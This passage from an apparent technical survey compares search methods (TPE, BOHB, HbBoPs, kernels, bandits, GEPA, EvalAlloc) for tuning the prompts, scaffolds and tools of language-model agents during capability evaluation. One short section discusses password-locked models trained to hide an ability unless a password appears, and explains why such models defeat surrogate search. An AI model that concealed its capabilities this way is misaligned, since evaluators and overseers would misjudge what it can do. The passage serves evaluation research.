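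The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) doesn't predict scores at all. Falkner, Klein and Hutter (2018), in *BOHB*, describe how it works. It divides past configurations into a good group and a bad group, estimates how common each choice is in both, and tests the configuration with the highest ratio

l(x)/g(x) = frequency among the good / frequency among the bad.

Suppose the search has tested 40 configurations and counts the best 8 as good and the other 32 as bad. Six of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones use a debugger, so the ratio of the debugger's share in the good group to its share in the bad group is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If half the good group and a quarter of the bad group use a plan-first scaffold, its ratio is 2. The basic method treats the two choices as independent and multiplies their ratios, so a configuration with both gets a ratio of 6. Multiplying would be a mistake if the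 debugger and the scaffold interfere with each other.

The best surrogate depends on the settings being tuned. On a two-dimensional test function and a simple image classifier with four numerical settings, Snoek and colleagues' Gaussian process needed fewer than half as many tests as TPE to find the best values. Falkner and colleagues left Gaussian processes out of a test with many on-or-off settings because earlier work had found them unsuitable for such problems. In that test, SMAC and TPE quickly beat random search.

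### BOHB: a surrogate inside Hyperband

Hyperband makes fast progress early, but its random choice of configurations holds it back as the budget grows. Ordinary Bayesian optimization has the opposite weakness, since it starts slowly and tests every configuration in full. Falkner and colleagues' BOHB combines the two methods. Hyperband decides how many configurations to start and when to stop them, while a version of TPE chooses which ones.

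BOHB records scores separately for each level of resource and fits its model at the highest level with enough results. For d settings, the model needs d + 3 tested configurations. The space of 10,240 configurations has nine settings (a prompt, a scaffold, six tools and a recipe), so BOHB would choose at random until it had tested 12 configurations and then start using the model. BOHB also replaces TPE's separate frequencies for each setting with one joint estimate, which can represent interference between a tool and a scaffold.

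Falkner and colleagues compared the methods on conventional machine-learning models. When tuning six settings of a small neural network, Hyperband was initially about three times as fast as random search. Given enough time, TPE and Gaussian processes overtook both. BOHB reached Hyperband's final result about 100 times faster than Hyperband did, and ended with a better configuration than the others. Most of these tests used statistical models fitted to past training results, which made it practical to repeat them hundreds of times.

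BOHB lost its advantage on a harder, artificial problem with 64 settings. SMAC and TPE overtook it because noise made the small tests useless for predicting the full ones. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) also warns that BOHB may be slower than ordinary Bayesian optimization when small tests don't represent full ones. BOHB limits the damage by still choosing a fixed share of its configurations at random. If that share is a third and Hyperband has five brackets, BOHB takes at most 15 times as long as random search. That limit is little help to an evaluator with money for only one search, so the pilot comparing small and full runs matters just as much here.

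### HbBoPs: the same idea for prompts

Schneider and colleagues adapted the combination to prompts in a method called HbBoPs. A prompt has no numerical settings, so they turn it into an embedding. A standard embedding has 768 numbers, too many for a Gaussian process to learn from a few dozen tests. HbBoPs embeds the instructions and the worked examples separately, then trains a small neural network, jointly with the Gaussian process, to compress both embeddings into ten numbers that help predict the score.

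They tested it on ten harmless tasks with three language models. Each search had 250 prompts, made from 5 instructions and 50 sets of examples, and could afford as many calls as 25 full tests. That is 10 percent of the grid, compared with 18 percent in the worked case. Errors on new questions, on a scale from 0 for the best prompt to 1 for the worst, averaged:

| Method | Error |
|---|---:|
| Random search | 0.214 |
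| Gaussian process on raw embeddings | 0.211 |
| MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer that uses TPE | 0.198 |
| Successive halving | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | 0.150 |

The plain Gaussian process barely beat random search. Successive halving, which has no surrogate, did much better than either. HbBoPs improved on successive halving mainly when the budget was small. At a quarter of the full budget, its average error was 24 percent lower. At the full budget, the median gain on new questions was about zero for all three models.

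The surrogate did keep finding prompts that scored better on the questions used in the search, and with the full budget it cut Hyperband's error on them by 31 percent. Schneider and colleagues suggest that both HbBoPs and successive halving had by then found prompts close to the best on the search questions, and that such prompts aren't necessarily the best on others. An evaluator who judged the surrogate by search scores alone would therefore overrate it.

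### Whole prompt settings and agent pipelines

In *Cost-Aware Preference-Based Bayesian Optimization for Structured Prompt Configuration of Large Language Models*, Saeed, Saba and Candelieri search a space much like an evaluator's, with 23,328 configurations made from nine choices, including the instruction template, the output format, the number of examples and the temperature. Their surrogate model scores a configuration by adding up a value for each choice. It learns these values by comparing pairs of tested configurations to see which did better. Tests use 15, 40 or 100 percent of the questions, and the search regularly runs a full test on the leading candidate from the partial tests.

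They first ran the method on simulated scores. It chose configurations with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, compared with 87 to 95 percent for a Gaussian process and 82 to 92 percent for random search with full tests. The regular full tests contributed most, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points without them.

With real models the gains were much smaller. When two small language models did harmless classification of reviews and news, the method averaged 76.5 percent accuracy, against 74.3 for the Gaussian process, 74.5 for Hyperband and 73.1 for random search at mixed test sizes. Each setting was repeated five times, and none of the differences within individual settings was statistically significant. The rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions for untested configurations and their scores was about 0.81 in simulation but 0.25 with real models. Part of that drop is noise, because each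 real score came from only 80 questions. Simulated results still look like a poor guide to how well a surrogate will do on a real evaluation.

*AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging comparison. The researchers searched for the best model and number of attempts at each step of pipelines that, for example, find documents and then answer a question. After 50 trials on harmless tasks, Bayesian optimization and random search chose pipelines that scored within a point of each other on four of six datasets. Bayesian optimization was 6 points worse on one and 12 points better on another. Neither method found the best known configuration on any of the six datasets.

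Wang and colleagues blame abrupt changes in score between neighbouring configurations, which cause errors in a surrogate that predicts similar scores for similar configurations. They were promoting a rival method, in which a language model proposes the next trial, so they had little reason to tune the Bayesian baseline carefully. Their scores were also noisy, because each trial used only 50 examples. At a success rate of 70 percent, that gives a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is enough to make scores appear to change abruptly when the true success rates vary smoothly.

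Bayesian optimization can also search for cheaper configurations. *MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025) used it to choose a language model for each role in a team of agents on GAIA, the harmless assistant benchmark. The method describes each model by numbers for its abilities and prices, and fits one Gaussian process to accuracy and another to cost. It then looks for teams that no other team beats on both accuracy and cost. The teams it chose performed about as well on average as the random teams tested at the start of the search, and cost over 45 percent less. This doesn't show that the search would find a stronger team, which is what a capability evaluation needs. The evaluator also can't replace the model under test, though the method could help choose cheaper models for supporting roles.

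### How many settings and how many tests

According to Frazier, most successful uses of Bayesian optimization involve 20 or fewer numerical settings and at most a few hundred tests. *Integrating Human Expertise in Continuous Spaces* (2024) finds that performance already declines markedly from about ten settings. However, *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) tuned 47 discrete settings of a mathematical solver by searching a random low-dimensional slice of the space. This approach can work when only a few settings matter much.

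The trials with language models also suggest a minimum number of tests. With 25 full tests, a plain Gaussian process hardly beat random search over prompts, and with 50 it gave mixed results on pipelines. It is more likely to work well with up to about ten mostly numerical settings and roughly 50 to a few hundred tests. With fewer tests, there is better evidence for dropping weak configurations early.

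The full space of 10,240 configurations is near the edge of this range, because representing the choices of prompt, scaffold, tools and recipe takes 7 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 20 yes-or-no variables. At 40 runs per test, the budget of 2,304 runs allows 57 tests. That is enough to roughly estimate 20 separate effects, but far too few to estimate each of the 160 possible interactions between pairs of choices. Using BOHB or a similar hybrid, and still picking some configurations at random, would be safer than relying on the surrogate alone.

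The evaluator can run all 64 configurations on the list, so a surrogate helps only by sharing results between similar configurations. It could help most at the first cut of successive halving, which, after six runs per configuration, drops the best one in about 18 percent of searches. Ranking by predicted scores would lower that risk if configurations with the same scaffold and tools score alike, and could raise it if they don't. The evaluator can check this before cutting by hiding each configuration's score in turn, predicting it from the other 63, and comparing the errors with those from guessing the average.

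## Whether configuration spaces are smooth enough to model

A surrogate model can use one configuration's results to predict the score of a similar configuration only if similar configurations score alike. For a numerical setting such as temperature, a small change in the setting must make only a small change in the score. Prompts, scaffolds and tools have no natural order, so smoothness must be defined differently for them.

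One option is to define smoothness using Hamming distance, the number of settings on which two configurations differ. A space is smooth in this sense if configurations that differ in one or two settings usually have similar scores. In the full space of 10,240 configurations, each has 20 others that differ from it in one setting and 160 that differ in two. If the space is smooth, an evaluator who tests one configuration also learns something about these 180 without testing them.

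The other option is to ask whether effects add up:

score = baseline + prompt effect + scaffold effect + tool effects + recipe effect.

An additive space can be easy to model even when single changes matter a lot. If a debugger always adds 40 points, a few tests with and without it are enough to learn that. The difficulty comes from interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. For two possible changes, the interaction is

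score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither,

which is zero when the effects add.

### Settings that exist only sometimes

Conditional settings, which matter only when another setting is on, can make a space look larger than it is. Suppose an agent's web browser can be on or off, with four possible page limits and two search engines. Multiplying the options gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 configurations, but only nine are different, because the page limit and search engine do nothing when the browser is off. A surrogate without this information treats the eight versions without a browser as different, so the optimizer may spend money testing several of them.

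The simplest way to handle inactive settings is to give them all the same value, "absent". A tree kernel instead compares two configurations only on the settings that both have. Results from one agent with a browser then help predict how page limits affect another, while results from an agent without a browser help only with the settings they share, such as the prompt.

Other kernels make different assumptions about smoothness. A Hamming kernel lowers the correlation between two configurations' scores for each setting that differs. If one difference leaves a correlation of 0.8, two leave 0.64, and differences in all nine settings of the full space leave 0.13. An additive kernel learns a separate effect for each setting, so the scores of two configurations that share only a debugger still both help estimate the debugger's effect.

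A search can also avoid modelling the whole space by staying in a trust region, the set of configurations within a few changes of a good one. The region grows when the search finds improvements and shrinks when it doesn't. The space then has to be smooth only near the good configuration. The search can miss a better configuration elsewhere, so it helps to run several searches from different starting points, each with its own region.

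Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, combine several of these ideas to tune the scaffold of a coding agent. They group the settings by function, such as memory or caching, and use the kernel

k(x, x′) = Σ α_g² k_g(x, x′) + β² Σ k_g(x, x′) k_h(x, x′).

The first sum gives each group g its own effect, and the second allows interactions between pairs of groups. The model starts by assuming that most settings don't matter and that interactions are small, and departs from these assumptions only when the scores don't fit them. Trust regions then limit where the method searches.

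### A planner that never called its solver

Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, found a very large interaction between the choices of model for an agent's two roles. The agent has a planner, which can answer directly or pass the question on, and a solver with search tools. They tested all 81 planner-solver combinations of nine models on 199 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several documents. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine on its own, scored 31.71 percent when it filled both roles. When it was the solver and Ministral 3 8B, a small and cheap model, was the planner, the agent scored 74.27 percent, the highest of any combination.

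Opus did badly as a planner because it tended to answer from memory. With seven of the nine solvers, the logs show that it never called the solver at all. The choice of solver had become a conditional setting without anyone designing it that way, and all nine combinations with Opus as planner scored between 31.71 and 31.96 percent. Four of the 81 results show the effect:

| Planner | Claude Haiku 4.5 as solver | Claude Opus 4.6 as solver |
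|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.77% | 31.71% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 32.42% | 74.27% |

From the top left, changing either model alone makes almost no difference, but changing both adds 42.5 points. The interaction is 74.27 − 32.42 − 31.71 + 31.77, or about 42 points. An evaluator who compared solvers only behind Opus would conclude that the solver doesn't matter.

Hua and colleagues argue from results like this that a search has to evaluate whole combinations, because choosing the model for each role separately is generally not enough. But in their full table, an additive model with one effect for each model as planner and another for each model as solver explains 84 percent of the variation among the 81 scores. It estimates that Opus is 22 points below average as a planner and 8 points above average as a solver, which makes it the best solver of the nine. Effects specific to each role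 would therefore have predicted the main HotpotQA result, but a single measure of each model's strength would not have.

The additive model is less reliable at picking the best pair. It ranks Claude 3 Haiku as planner with Opus as solver first, but that pair came second with 73.25 percent, about two questions behind the best. It also predicts a score only 0.2 points lower for gpt-oss-120b with Opus, which scored 64.59 percent and came 23rd. A little noise could have reversed their predicted order. The model's effects were also estimated from all 81 scores, and a real search would have to estimate them from far fewer. An additive model is better suited to making a shortlist, which the evaluator then tests in full.

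The same table shows why a Hamming kernel needs a separate weight for each setting. Scores of combinations with the same planner have a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.2 for combinations with the same solver. With a single weight, the kernel would underestimate the first correlation and overestimate the second.

### Search results on the same agents

Hua and colleagues then ran each search method 50 times, on HotpotQA and on MathQA, where one model answers harmless mathematics questions and another criticises the answers. Matrix UCB-E is UCB-E applied to the grid of combinations and questions, here with a budget of 20 percent of the grid. Arm Elimination drops combinations by confidence interval. The average results were:

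| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Runs | MathQA accuracy | Runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full grid | 74.27% | 16,168 | 98.84% | 14,961 |
| Matrix UCB-E | 73.54% | 3,234 | 98.37% | 2,993 |
| Arm Elimination | 73.19% | 4,283 | 98.83% | 3,356 |
| Bayesian optimization | 73.33% | 3,996 | 95.41% | 3,666 |
| Random search | 72.25% | 4,192 | 98.17% | 3,880 |

Bayesian optimization did worse than random search on MathQA, but the space should have been easy to model. All nine combinations with Opus as the answering model beat all 72 others, whatever the critic. The worst of those nine scored 95.95 percent, which is above Bayesian optimization's average, so some of its searches must have chosen a different answering model. Random search had enough runs to test about 21 combinations in full, which gives a 94 percent chance of including at least one of the nine. The more likely explanation is therefore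 a badly fitted surrogate or poor search settings, so the result is weak evidence against modelling configuration spaces in general.

Predicting the missing scores from low-rank patterns also failed. On HotpotQA, the low-rank version of UCB-E averaged 67.83 percent with a tenth of the grid evaluated and 61.51 percent with half of it evaluated. Zhou and colleagues had found that this approach saved runs on hard sets of prompts, but Hua and colleagues suggest its assumptions are too rigid for larger sets of combinations.

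The report is inconsistent about which method is best, but neither of the two it favors uses a surrogate. Its results section calls Matrix UCB-E the strongest, while its conclusion says that Arm Elimination, the software's default for adaptive search, offers the most consistent balance of cost and quality. Neither is clearly better in the table, since Matrix UCB-E did better on HotpotQA with fewer runs and Arm Elimination did better on MathQA with slightly more.

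### Whether scaffold components add up

An evaluator can vary much more than the models in two roles. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five scaffold components: planning instructions, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 HotpotQA questions. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

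An additive model with one effect per component explained 92 percent of the variation among the 32 scores. When Liu left out each subset in turn and predicted its score from the others, the additive model still explained 87 percent. Adding an interaction for every pair of components raised the fit to all 32 scores to 94 percent but lowered the figure for left-out scores to 75 percent, because 32 scores are too few to estimate so many effects. On this evidence, an evaluator with a few dozen tests should start with an additive model, even if some interactions exist.

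However, the 92 percent mostly reflects the effect of one component, the tools. Subsets with tools averaged 0.204, and subsets without them averaged 0.043. As Liu acknowledges, the tool instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer, so the subsets without tools were at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to search. Among the 16 subsets with tools, additive effects explain only 37 percent of the variation.

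The remaining 63 percent could be interactions or noise. Liu repeated some configurations with ten random seeds, and the standard deviation of a single configuration's score was typically about 0.04. The scores of the 16 subsets with tools, each measured once, also have a standard deviation of 0.04, so noise alone could account for most of the differences between them.

One apparent interaction shrank when Liu collected more data. In the first sweep, adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.067, while adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094. Over the ten seeds, the drop with tools alone was 0.018 and not statistically significant. Liu also found that a component helped a larger set more than a smaller one in 183 of 325 cases. Noise alone would produce about half, and the confidence interval for the count includes half.

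Liu concludes that adding components one at a time is an unreliable way to search, but the paper's results don't support its main example. Liu claims that on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, such a search would stop at tools alone, with 22 percent accuracy. But accuracy rises to 33 percent when reflection is added to tools, and to 43 percent, the best score reported, when structured reasoning is added as well. A search that took the best available step each time would have reached that score.

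The results also changed with the model and the wording. Llama 3.1 70B did better when reflection was added to tools, while the 8B version did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components, which leaves almost nothing to gain from a search. When Liu reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the rankings of six configurations correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. Noise probably explains part of that, but an evaluator still can't assume that a component's measured effect will hold under a new wording.

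### Tuning a coding agent by hand and by program

*HARBOR* shows how noise can mislead a search over many small features. Sengupta and Wang tuned a coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 ordinary computer tasks such as system administration and updating old code. The model was gpt-5.4-nano. With all the optional features off, the agent solved 15 tasks. They then spent several rounds adding features by hand:

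| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| All optional features off | 15 |
| Five features for memory, caching and similar functions | 17 |
| The same, plus a step in which the model checks its own answer | 13 |
| The five features plus three published techniques, without the self-check | 12 |

If the 89 tasks are a sample from a wider set, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 5 tasks. The rise from 15 to 17 is less than half a standard error, and the fall from 17 to 12 is about one. Sengupta and Wang give a margin of ±3 tasks for each score at 90 percent confidence, but the formula they cite gives about ±6. The margin is smaller if these 89 tasks are the only ones that matter. Sengupta and Wang also report that the gap between 17 and 12 recurred in separate sweeps.

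The logs are better evidence than the totals. The self-check step mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones, though another team had reported gains from a similar step with a stronger model. In the last round, one of the new techniques shortened long tool outputs before the cache stored them. Later steps retrieved the shortened versions, and tasks that needed exact lines failed. Both features were reasonable on their own, so the failures came from an interaction between them, which can be traced in the logs.

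The automated search did no better than the best manual round. The configuration it returned had two features and solved 17 tasks. Over the whole study, five configurations it proposed solved 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 tasks, an average of 16.6. That is 1.6 above the score with everything off, with a standard error of about 4. The program that ran these searches used a simpler regression instead of the Gaussian process, so the results don't directly test the kernel described earlier.

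The third and fourth of the five proposals accidentally tested noise, because their features never took effect and both ran the agent with everything off. They solved 15 and 19 tasks, and 19 was the highest score in the study. A search that kept only its best result would have led to crediting two features that had no effect.

Sengupta and Wang describe one more search in detail, which ran 19 tests of only eight tasks each. The agent with every feature off solved none of the eight. Three quite different configurations tied for the best score, two out of eight. The search returned one with five features on, but the program's own monitoring flagged four of those five as never having taken effect.

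81 of the 89 tasks were solved by at least one configuration, and Sengupta and Wang take the gap between 17 and 81 as a measure of what better configurations could achieve. Luck could produce much of that gap. If every task had an 18 percent chance of success in each sweep, regardless of configuration, 12 sweeps would solve about 81 tasks at least once. Tasks differ in difficulty, so it would take more sweeps, but we can't tell from the 81 how much the configuration matters.

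### Finding features that make prompts smooth

Prompts are hard to compare by counting changes, because one word can reverse an instruction and a complete rewrite can keep its meaning. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to define the features on which prompts are compared. Their method, ReElicit, gives the model the prompts tried so far with their scores and has it propose a few features that might affect the score, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer's format. The model then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature without seeing the scores, and a Gaussian process learns to predict scores from the ratings. The model can propose new features as results come in.

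The theory behind the method assumes that some ideal set of ratings exists under which scores change smoothly. Let S be the most that a score can change per unit of distance between those ratings, and η the furthest that any prompt's actual ratings lie from its ideal ones. If the search finds a prompt within δ of the best according to its approximate model, its true shortfall is at most

δ + 2Sη.

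Suppose moving all the way along one feature can change the success rate by at most 50 points, and no prompt is misplaced by more than 0.1. The second term is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 10 points. That is twice the best configuration's lead in the worked case, so even fairly accurate ratings could still lead to choosing the wrong prompt.

The theorem doesn't show that such smooth ratings exist, but Lin and colleagues have some evidence that their features are useful. Using only 5 to 25 tested prompts, the surrogate predicted left-out scores better than the average score did. That comparison slightly favors the method, because ReElicit chooses the set of features with the lowest prediction error on the same scores. In a more direct test, replacing the surrogate's choices with random ones in the same feature space made the search worse.

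On ten harmless tasks, with 30 prompts tested per search, ReElicit was the best of five methods or statistically tied with the best every time. Its largest gain over the runner-up was about 5 points, on evaluating logical expressions. These scores come from the questions used in the search, so they don't show how well the chosen prompts do on new ones. Each prompt was tested on 250 or 500 questions, so a search took at least 7,500 runs, over three times the worked case's budget. The worked case allows 40 runs per test, so the surrogate would be fitted to much noisier scores.

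### When nothing works without one exact ingredient

None of these remedies helps much if every configuration without one exact ingredient scores zero. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) studies an artificial version of this problem with password-locked models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a particular password. In the simplest case, a password with one wrong letter works no better than no password. The score is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so the flat scores don't help a surrogate predict where the jump is.

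Ordinary scaffolds can have similar jumps. In Liu's experiment, the tool component included the command for submitting an answer, and all 16 subsets without that component scored below 0.1. Whichever of the other four components they included, they scored lower than the worst subset with tools. Someone who searched only those 16 subsets could have concluded that the model was simply bad at the questions.

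How much this matters depends on how many configurations contain the ingredient. If the model succeeds with only one of the eight prompts, 20 random tests from the full space of 10,240 configurations have a 93 percent chance of including that prompt. But if success requires a particular prompt, scaffold, tool and fine-tuning recipe together, only 32 configurations work. The 57 tests that the budget allows, at 40 runs each, have a 16 percent chance of including one of them. Searching the listed prompts cannot find the password if none of them contains it.

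Before the first success, a surrogate can do little more than spread the tests out. The evaluator can do this by choosing configurations so that every pair of options appears together at least once. Pairing every prompt with every scaffold takes at least 40 configurations, and the tools and recipes can vary across them. Covering every combination of prompt, scaffold and recipe takes at least 160 configurations, which exceeds the budget at 40 runs each.

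Partial credit helps only if a configuration can complete some steps without the missing ingredient, so it doesn't help when a password unlocks everything at once. Fine-tuning may help in that case, because it changes the model directly and doesn't require anyone to guess the password.

### Checks before relying on a surrogate

An evaluator can start by confirming that every setting has an effect. Before each full test, HARBOR runs the agent on one quick task for about four minutes and checks the logs for signs that each feature took effect. Sengupta and Wang added checks like this after several features had gone unused unnoticed. An evaluator can also use these logs to find hidden conditional settings, such as a solver that the planner never calls.

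Running one configuration several times under different names is also worthwhile, because the spread of its scores shows how large a difference between configurations must be to stand out from noise. This adds no runs if the search would have repeated that configuration as many times anyway.

The main check is still to predict each configuration's score from all the others. The share of variation that the surrogate explains is

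1 − (sum of its squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average of the others).

Zero means that the surrogate is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means that it is worse. Noise also sets a ceiling below 100 percent, because no surrogate can predict luck. With the true success rates assumed earlier for the 64 configurations, and independent runs, the ceilings are:

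| Runs per configuration | Most that a perfect surrogate could explain |
|---:|---:|
| 6 | 14% |
| 36 | 48% |
| 200 | 84% |

A fairly good surrogate will therefore be hard to tell from a useless one at the first cut of successive halving, after six runs each. Even 18 runs each, which is half the budget, would raise the ceiling to only 32 percent.

Leaving out configurations one at a time can make a surrogate look more accurate than it is, because configurations similar to the hidden one remain in the data. If the search will include unfamiliar scaffolds, the evaluator should hide every configuration that uses a given scaffold and predict the results for all of them. It also helps to repeat the check on the stronger configurations alone, where Liu's additive model did much worse.

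If an evaluator suspects from the logs or an expert's advice that two settings interact, they can test all four combinations directly. If success rates are around 25 percent, an interaction of 20 points equals two standard errors after 75 runs of each combination. These 300 runs cost $1,500, about 13 percent of the worked case's budget. The evaluator can afford one or two such tests but not one for every pair, so the tests are best kept for settings that the finalists use.

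If the surrogate predicts left-out configurations no better than the average does, the evaluator should go back to a method that judges each configuration on its own runs. If the surrogate does better, it can help choose what to test next, and the few tests still run on random configurations provide new results for checking its predictions.

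## Writing new configurations during the search, and where expert hours go

The methods described so far choose among configurations listed or defined in advance. During elicitation, however, experts keep writing new prompts, and language models can now write both prompts and whole scaffolds. Because the list can keep growing, the evaluator must decide after every result whether to test a new configuration or do more runs of an old one.

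### Infinitely many arms

Bandit theory treats writing new configurations during the search as a problem with infinitely many arms. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, studied the version in which only the final choice counts. At each step the evaluator either runs a configuration already tried or draws a new one, whose true average score comes from a fixed distribution called the reservoir. Unlike a surrogate model, this approach doesn't require similar configurations to score alike.

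As with Hyperband, the evaluator has to trade the number of configurations against the number of runs for each. Suppose one new configuration in twenty succeeds 30 percent of the time and the rest succeed 10 percent of the time. If the evaluator in the worked case shares the 2,304 runs equally and picks the highest score, the chances are:

| New configurations | Runs each | At least one is good | The chosen one is good |
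|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 144 | 56% | 56% |
| 64 | 36 | 96% | 92% |
| 256 | 9 | over 99% | 80% |

Carpentier and Valko use a number β to describe how common near-best configurations are. They assume that the chance of drawing one within ε of the best possible average is roughly proportional to ε^β. If β is 1, halving ε halves that chance, and if β is 4 it divides it by 16. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, simple regret after T runs can shrink no faster than

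1/√T if β is at most 2, and 1/T^(1/β) if β is larger.

Halving the regret therefore takes four times the budget when β is 1 and 16 times when β is 4.

Their algorithm, SiRI, comes close to these rates. The number of new arms it draws is proportional to T^(β/2) when β is below 2, and almost proportional to T when β is larger. This is more than algorithms for cumulative regret draw. After pulling each arm once, SiRI keeps pulling the one with the highest upper confidence bound, much like UCB-E, and finally recommends the one with the most pulls. The theory doesn't give an actual number for the worked case because the formula contains an unspecified constant. One factor in the regret guarantee is raised to the 96th power, which makes it about 7,000 for a 5 percent chance of error.

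The fixed reservoir is also unrealistic here, because a writer who has read earlier results may produce better configurations as the search goes on, or may keep producing small variations on one idea. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) presents AB-MCTS, a method that searches for answers to coding problems. At each step it can generate a new answer or refine an old one, and it learns from the scores which is working better. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains that the method keeps a probability distribution of likely scores for each option, draws one score at random from each and takes the option with the highest draw. AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling on difficult coding benchmarks, particularly with large budgets. But it needs a reliable score for each answer, and a handful of pass-or-fail runs doesn't provide one for a configuration.

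### Propose, score, archive, select

Most systems that write their own configurations use the same basic loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives in pseudocode. The system selects some earlier candidates from an archive and shows them to a language model. The model writes a new candidate, and the system scores it and adds the candidate and its score to the archive.

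*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) applied this loop to whole scaffolds written as code. Its archive starts with standard designs, such as asking the model to reason step by step or revise its own answer. Most of the money goes on running the new agents rather than writing them.

GEPA is a version for prompts, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, tested on six harmless tasks in areas such as mathematics and answering questions from several documents. Each round has four steps:

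1. Choose an earlier prompt and run it on a few tasks.
2. Show a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and have it rewrite the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks.
4. If it scores higher than the old one, test it on a larger validation set and add it to the archive.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2 percent, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2. GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite from those that lead on at least one validation task, which keeps the archive diverse. In a test on four tasks with a smaller model, this raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the prompt with the best average score was always the one rewritten.

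GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task with the smaller model, and only two of its six searches would fit the budget in the worked case. GEPA used most of those runs for validation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest validating on fewer tasks to save money.

ShinkaEvolve, from Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, evolves programs, including scaffolds. One of its rules chooses which program to modify in proportion to

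1/(1 + exp(−λ × (score − median score))) × 1/(1 + number of earlier modifications),

where λ sets how strongly scores count. A program at the median that nobody has modified has a weight of 0.5. One with four earlier modifications has a weight of at most 0.2, however well it scores. ShinkaEvolve also compares the code of each new program with the archive before running it, and rejects near-copies. This check is cheap and could save an evaluator 36 runs each time.

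A bandit algorithm chooses which of several language models writes the next program. It rewards a model for how much its program improves on the one it modified, because rewarding the score itself would favour whichever model started from the best programs. An evaluator could use the same rule to compare human and automated writers.

A writer that reads transcripts also has an advantage over a surrogate model when every configuration scores zero, because the transcripts may still show that an agent found the right file and then used a broken tool.

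### Whether elaborate searches beat simple ones

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared these systems with two much simpler methods. The first samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second shows the model a few earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score.

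On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second method did so on six. Both methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems. In ten machine-learning competitions, the second method beat AIDE, a specialised system, on six, while independent sampling beat it on only two. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per mathematical problem, so these results show that the simple methods are competitive but not which method is best.

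The scaffold experiment is closest to an evaluator's problem. ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling each designed scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Each scaffold attempted 30 questions three times. All three methods chose scaffolds that scored over 10 points lower on the next year's questions, and all three did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. After ten repeats, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 percent chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a single test.

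Majority voting also lost about 5 points on the new questions, which were probably harder. Luck could explain much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that repeating every question about 60 times would reduce the standard deviation of a majority-vote score to 0.5 points, which implies about 2.2 points with three repeats. If 50 scaffolds were equally good and equally noisy, the highest score would be about 5 points too high.

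Their remedy is to test all the scaffolds cheaply and then retest the top fifth with more repeats. They estimate that this costs half as much as running the larger test on every scaffold. With this change, and with scaffolds compared by how often they win, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as majority voting over ten answers. It makes sense to include majority voting and a few independently written scaffolds in any search, because they take little effort to write and may perform best.

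### Where the runs should go

Luo and colleagues studied how to divide runs between guiding the search and choosing the winner. Their system, EvalAlloc, replaces the scoring step in ShinkaEvolve and in AdaEvolve, a similar framework. Each search made 80 proposals and had 300 tasks for scoring them, so testing every proposal on every task would take about 24,000 runs. They repeated every search with three random seeds on four harmless benchmarks: HotpotQA, HoVer (fact-checking), DROP (reading), and IFBench (instruction following).

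EvalAlloc works in three stages:

1. It tests the first ten working scaffolds on all 300 tasks. From the results it picks 54 tasks on which scaffolds tend to differ, and fits a model that predicts scores on the other tasks.
2. It tests each later scaffold on those 54 tasks and six others. The model fills in the missing scores so that every scaffold has an estimate for all 300 tasks.
3. After the last proposal, it uses successive halving to choose the winner, keeping 30, 15, 8 and finally one scaffold and reusing the earlier results.

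The first two stages use 30 percent of the full cost if every proposal works. On new tasks, the chosen scaffolds averaged, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| How the search spent its runs | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No runs, return the last working scaffold | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |
| Final selection only | 0.678 | 22.0% | 0.640 | 23.1% |
| Random half of the tasks for every scaffold | 0.691 | 42.4% | 0.689 | 49.3% |
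| A fifth of the tasks, then all for promising scaffolds | 0.695 | 46.6% | 0.701 | 56.0% |
| All tasks for every scaffold | 0.697 | 84.4% | 0.709 | 99.2% |
| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 43.8% | 0.723 | 46.4% |

Full evaluation cost less than 100 percent because programs that fail to run cost nothing.

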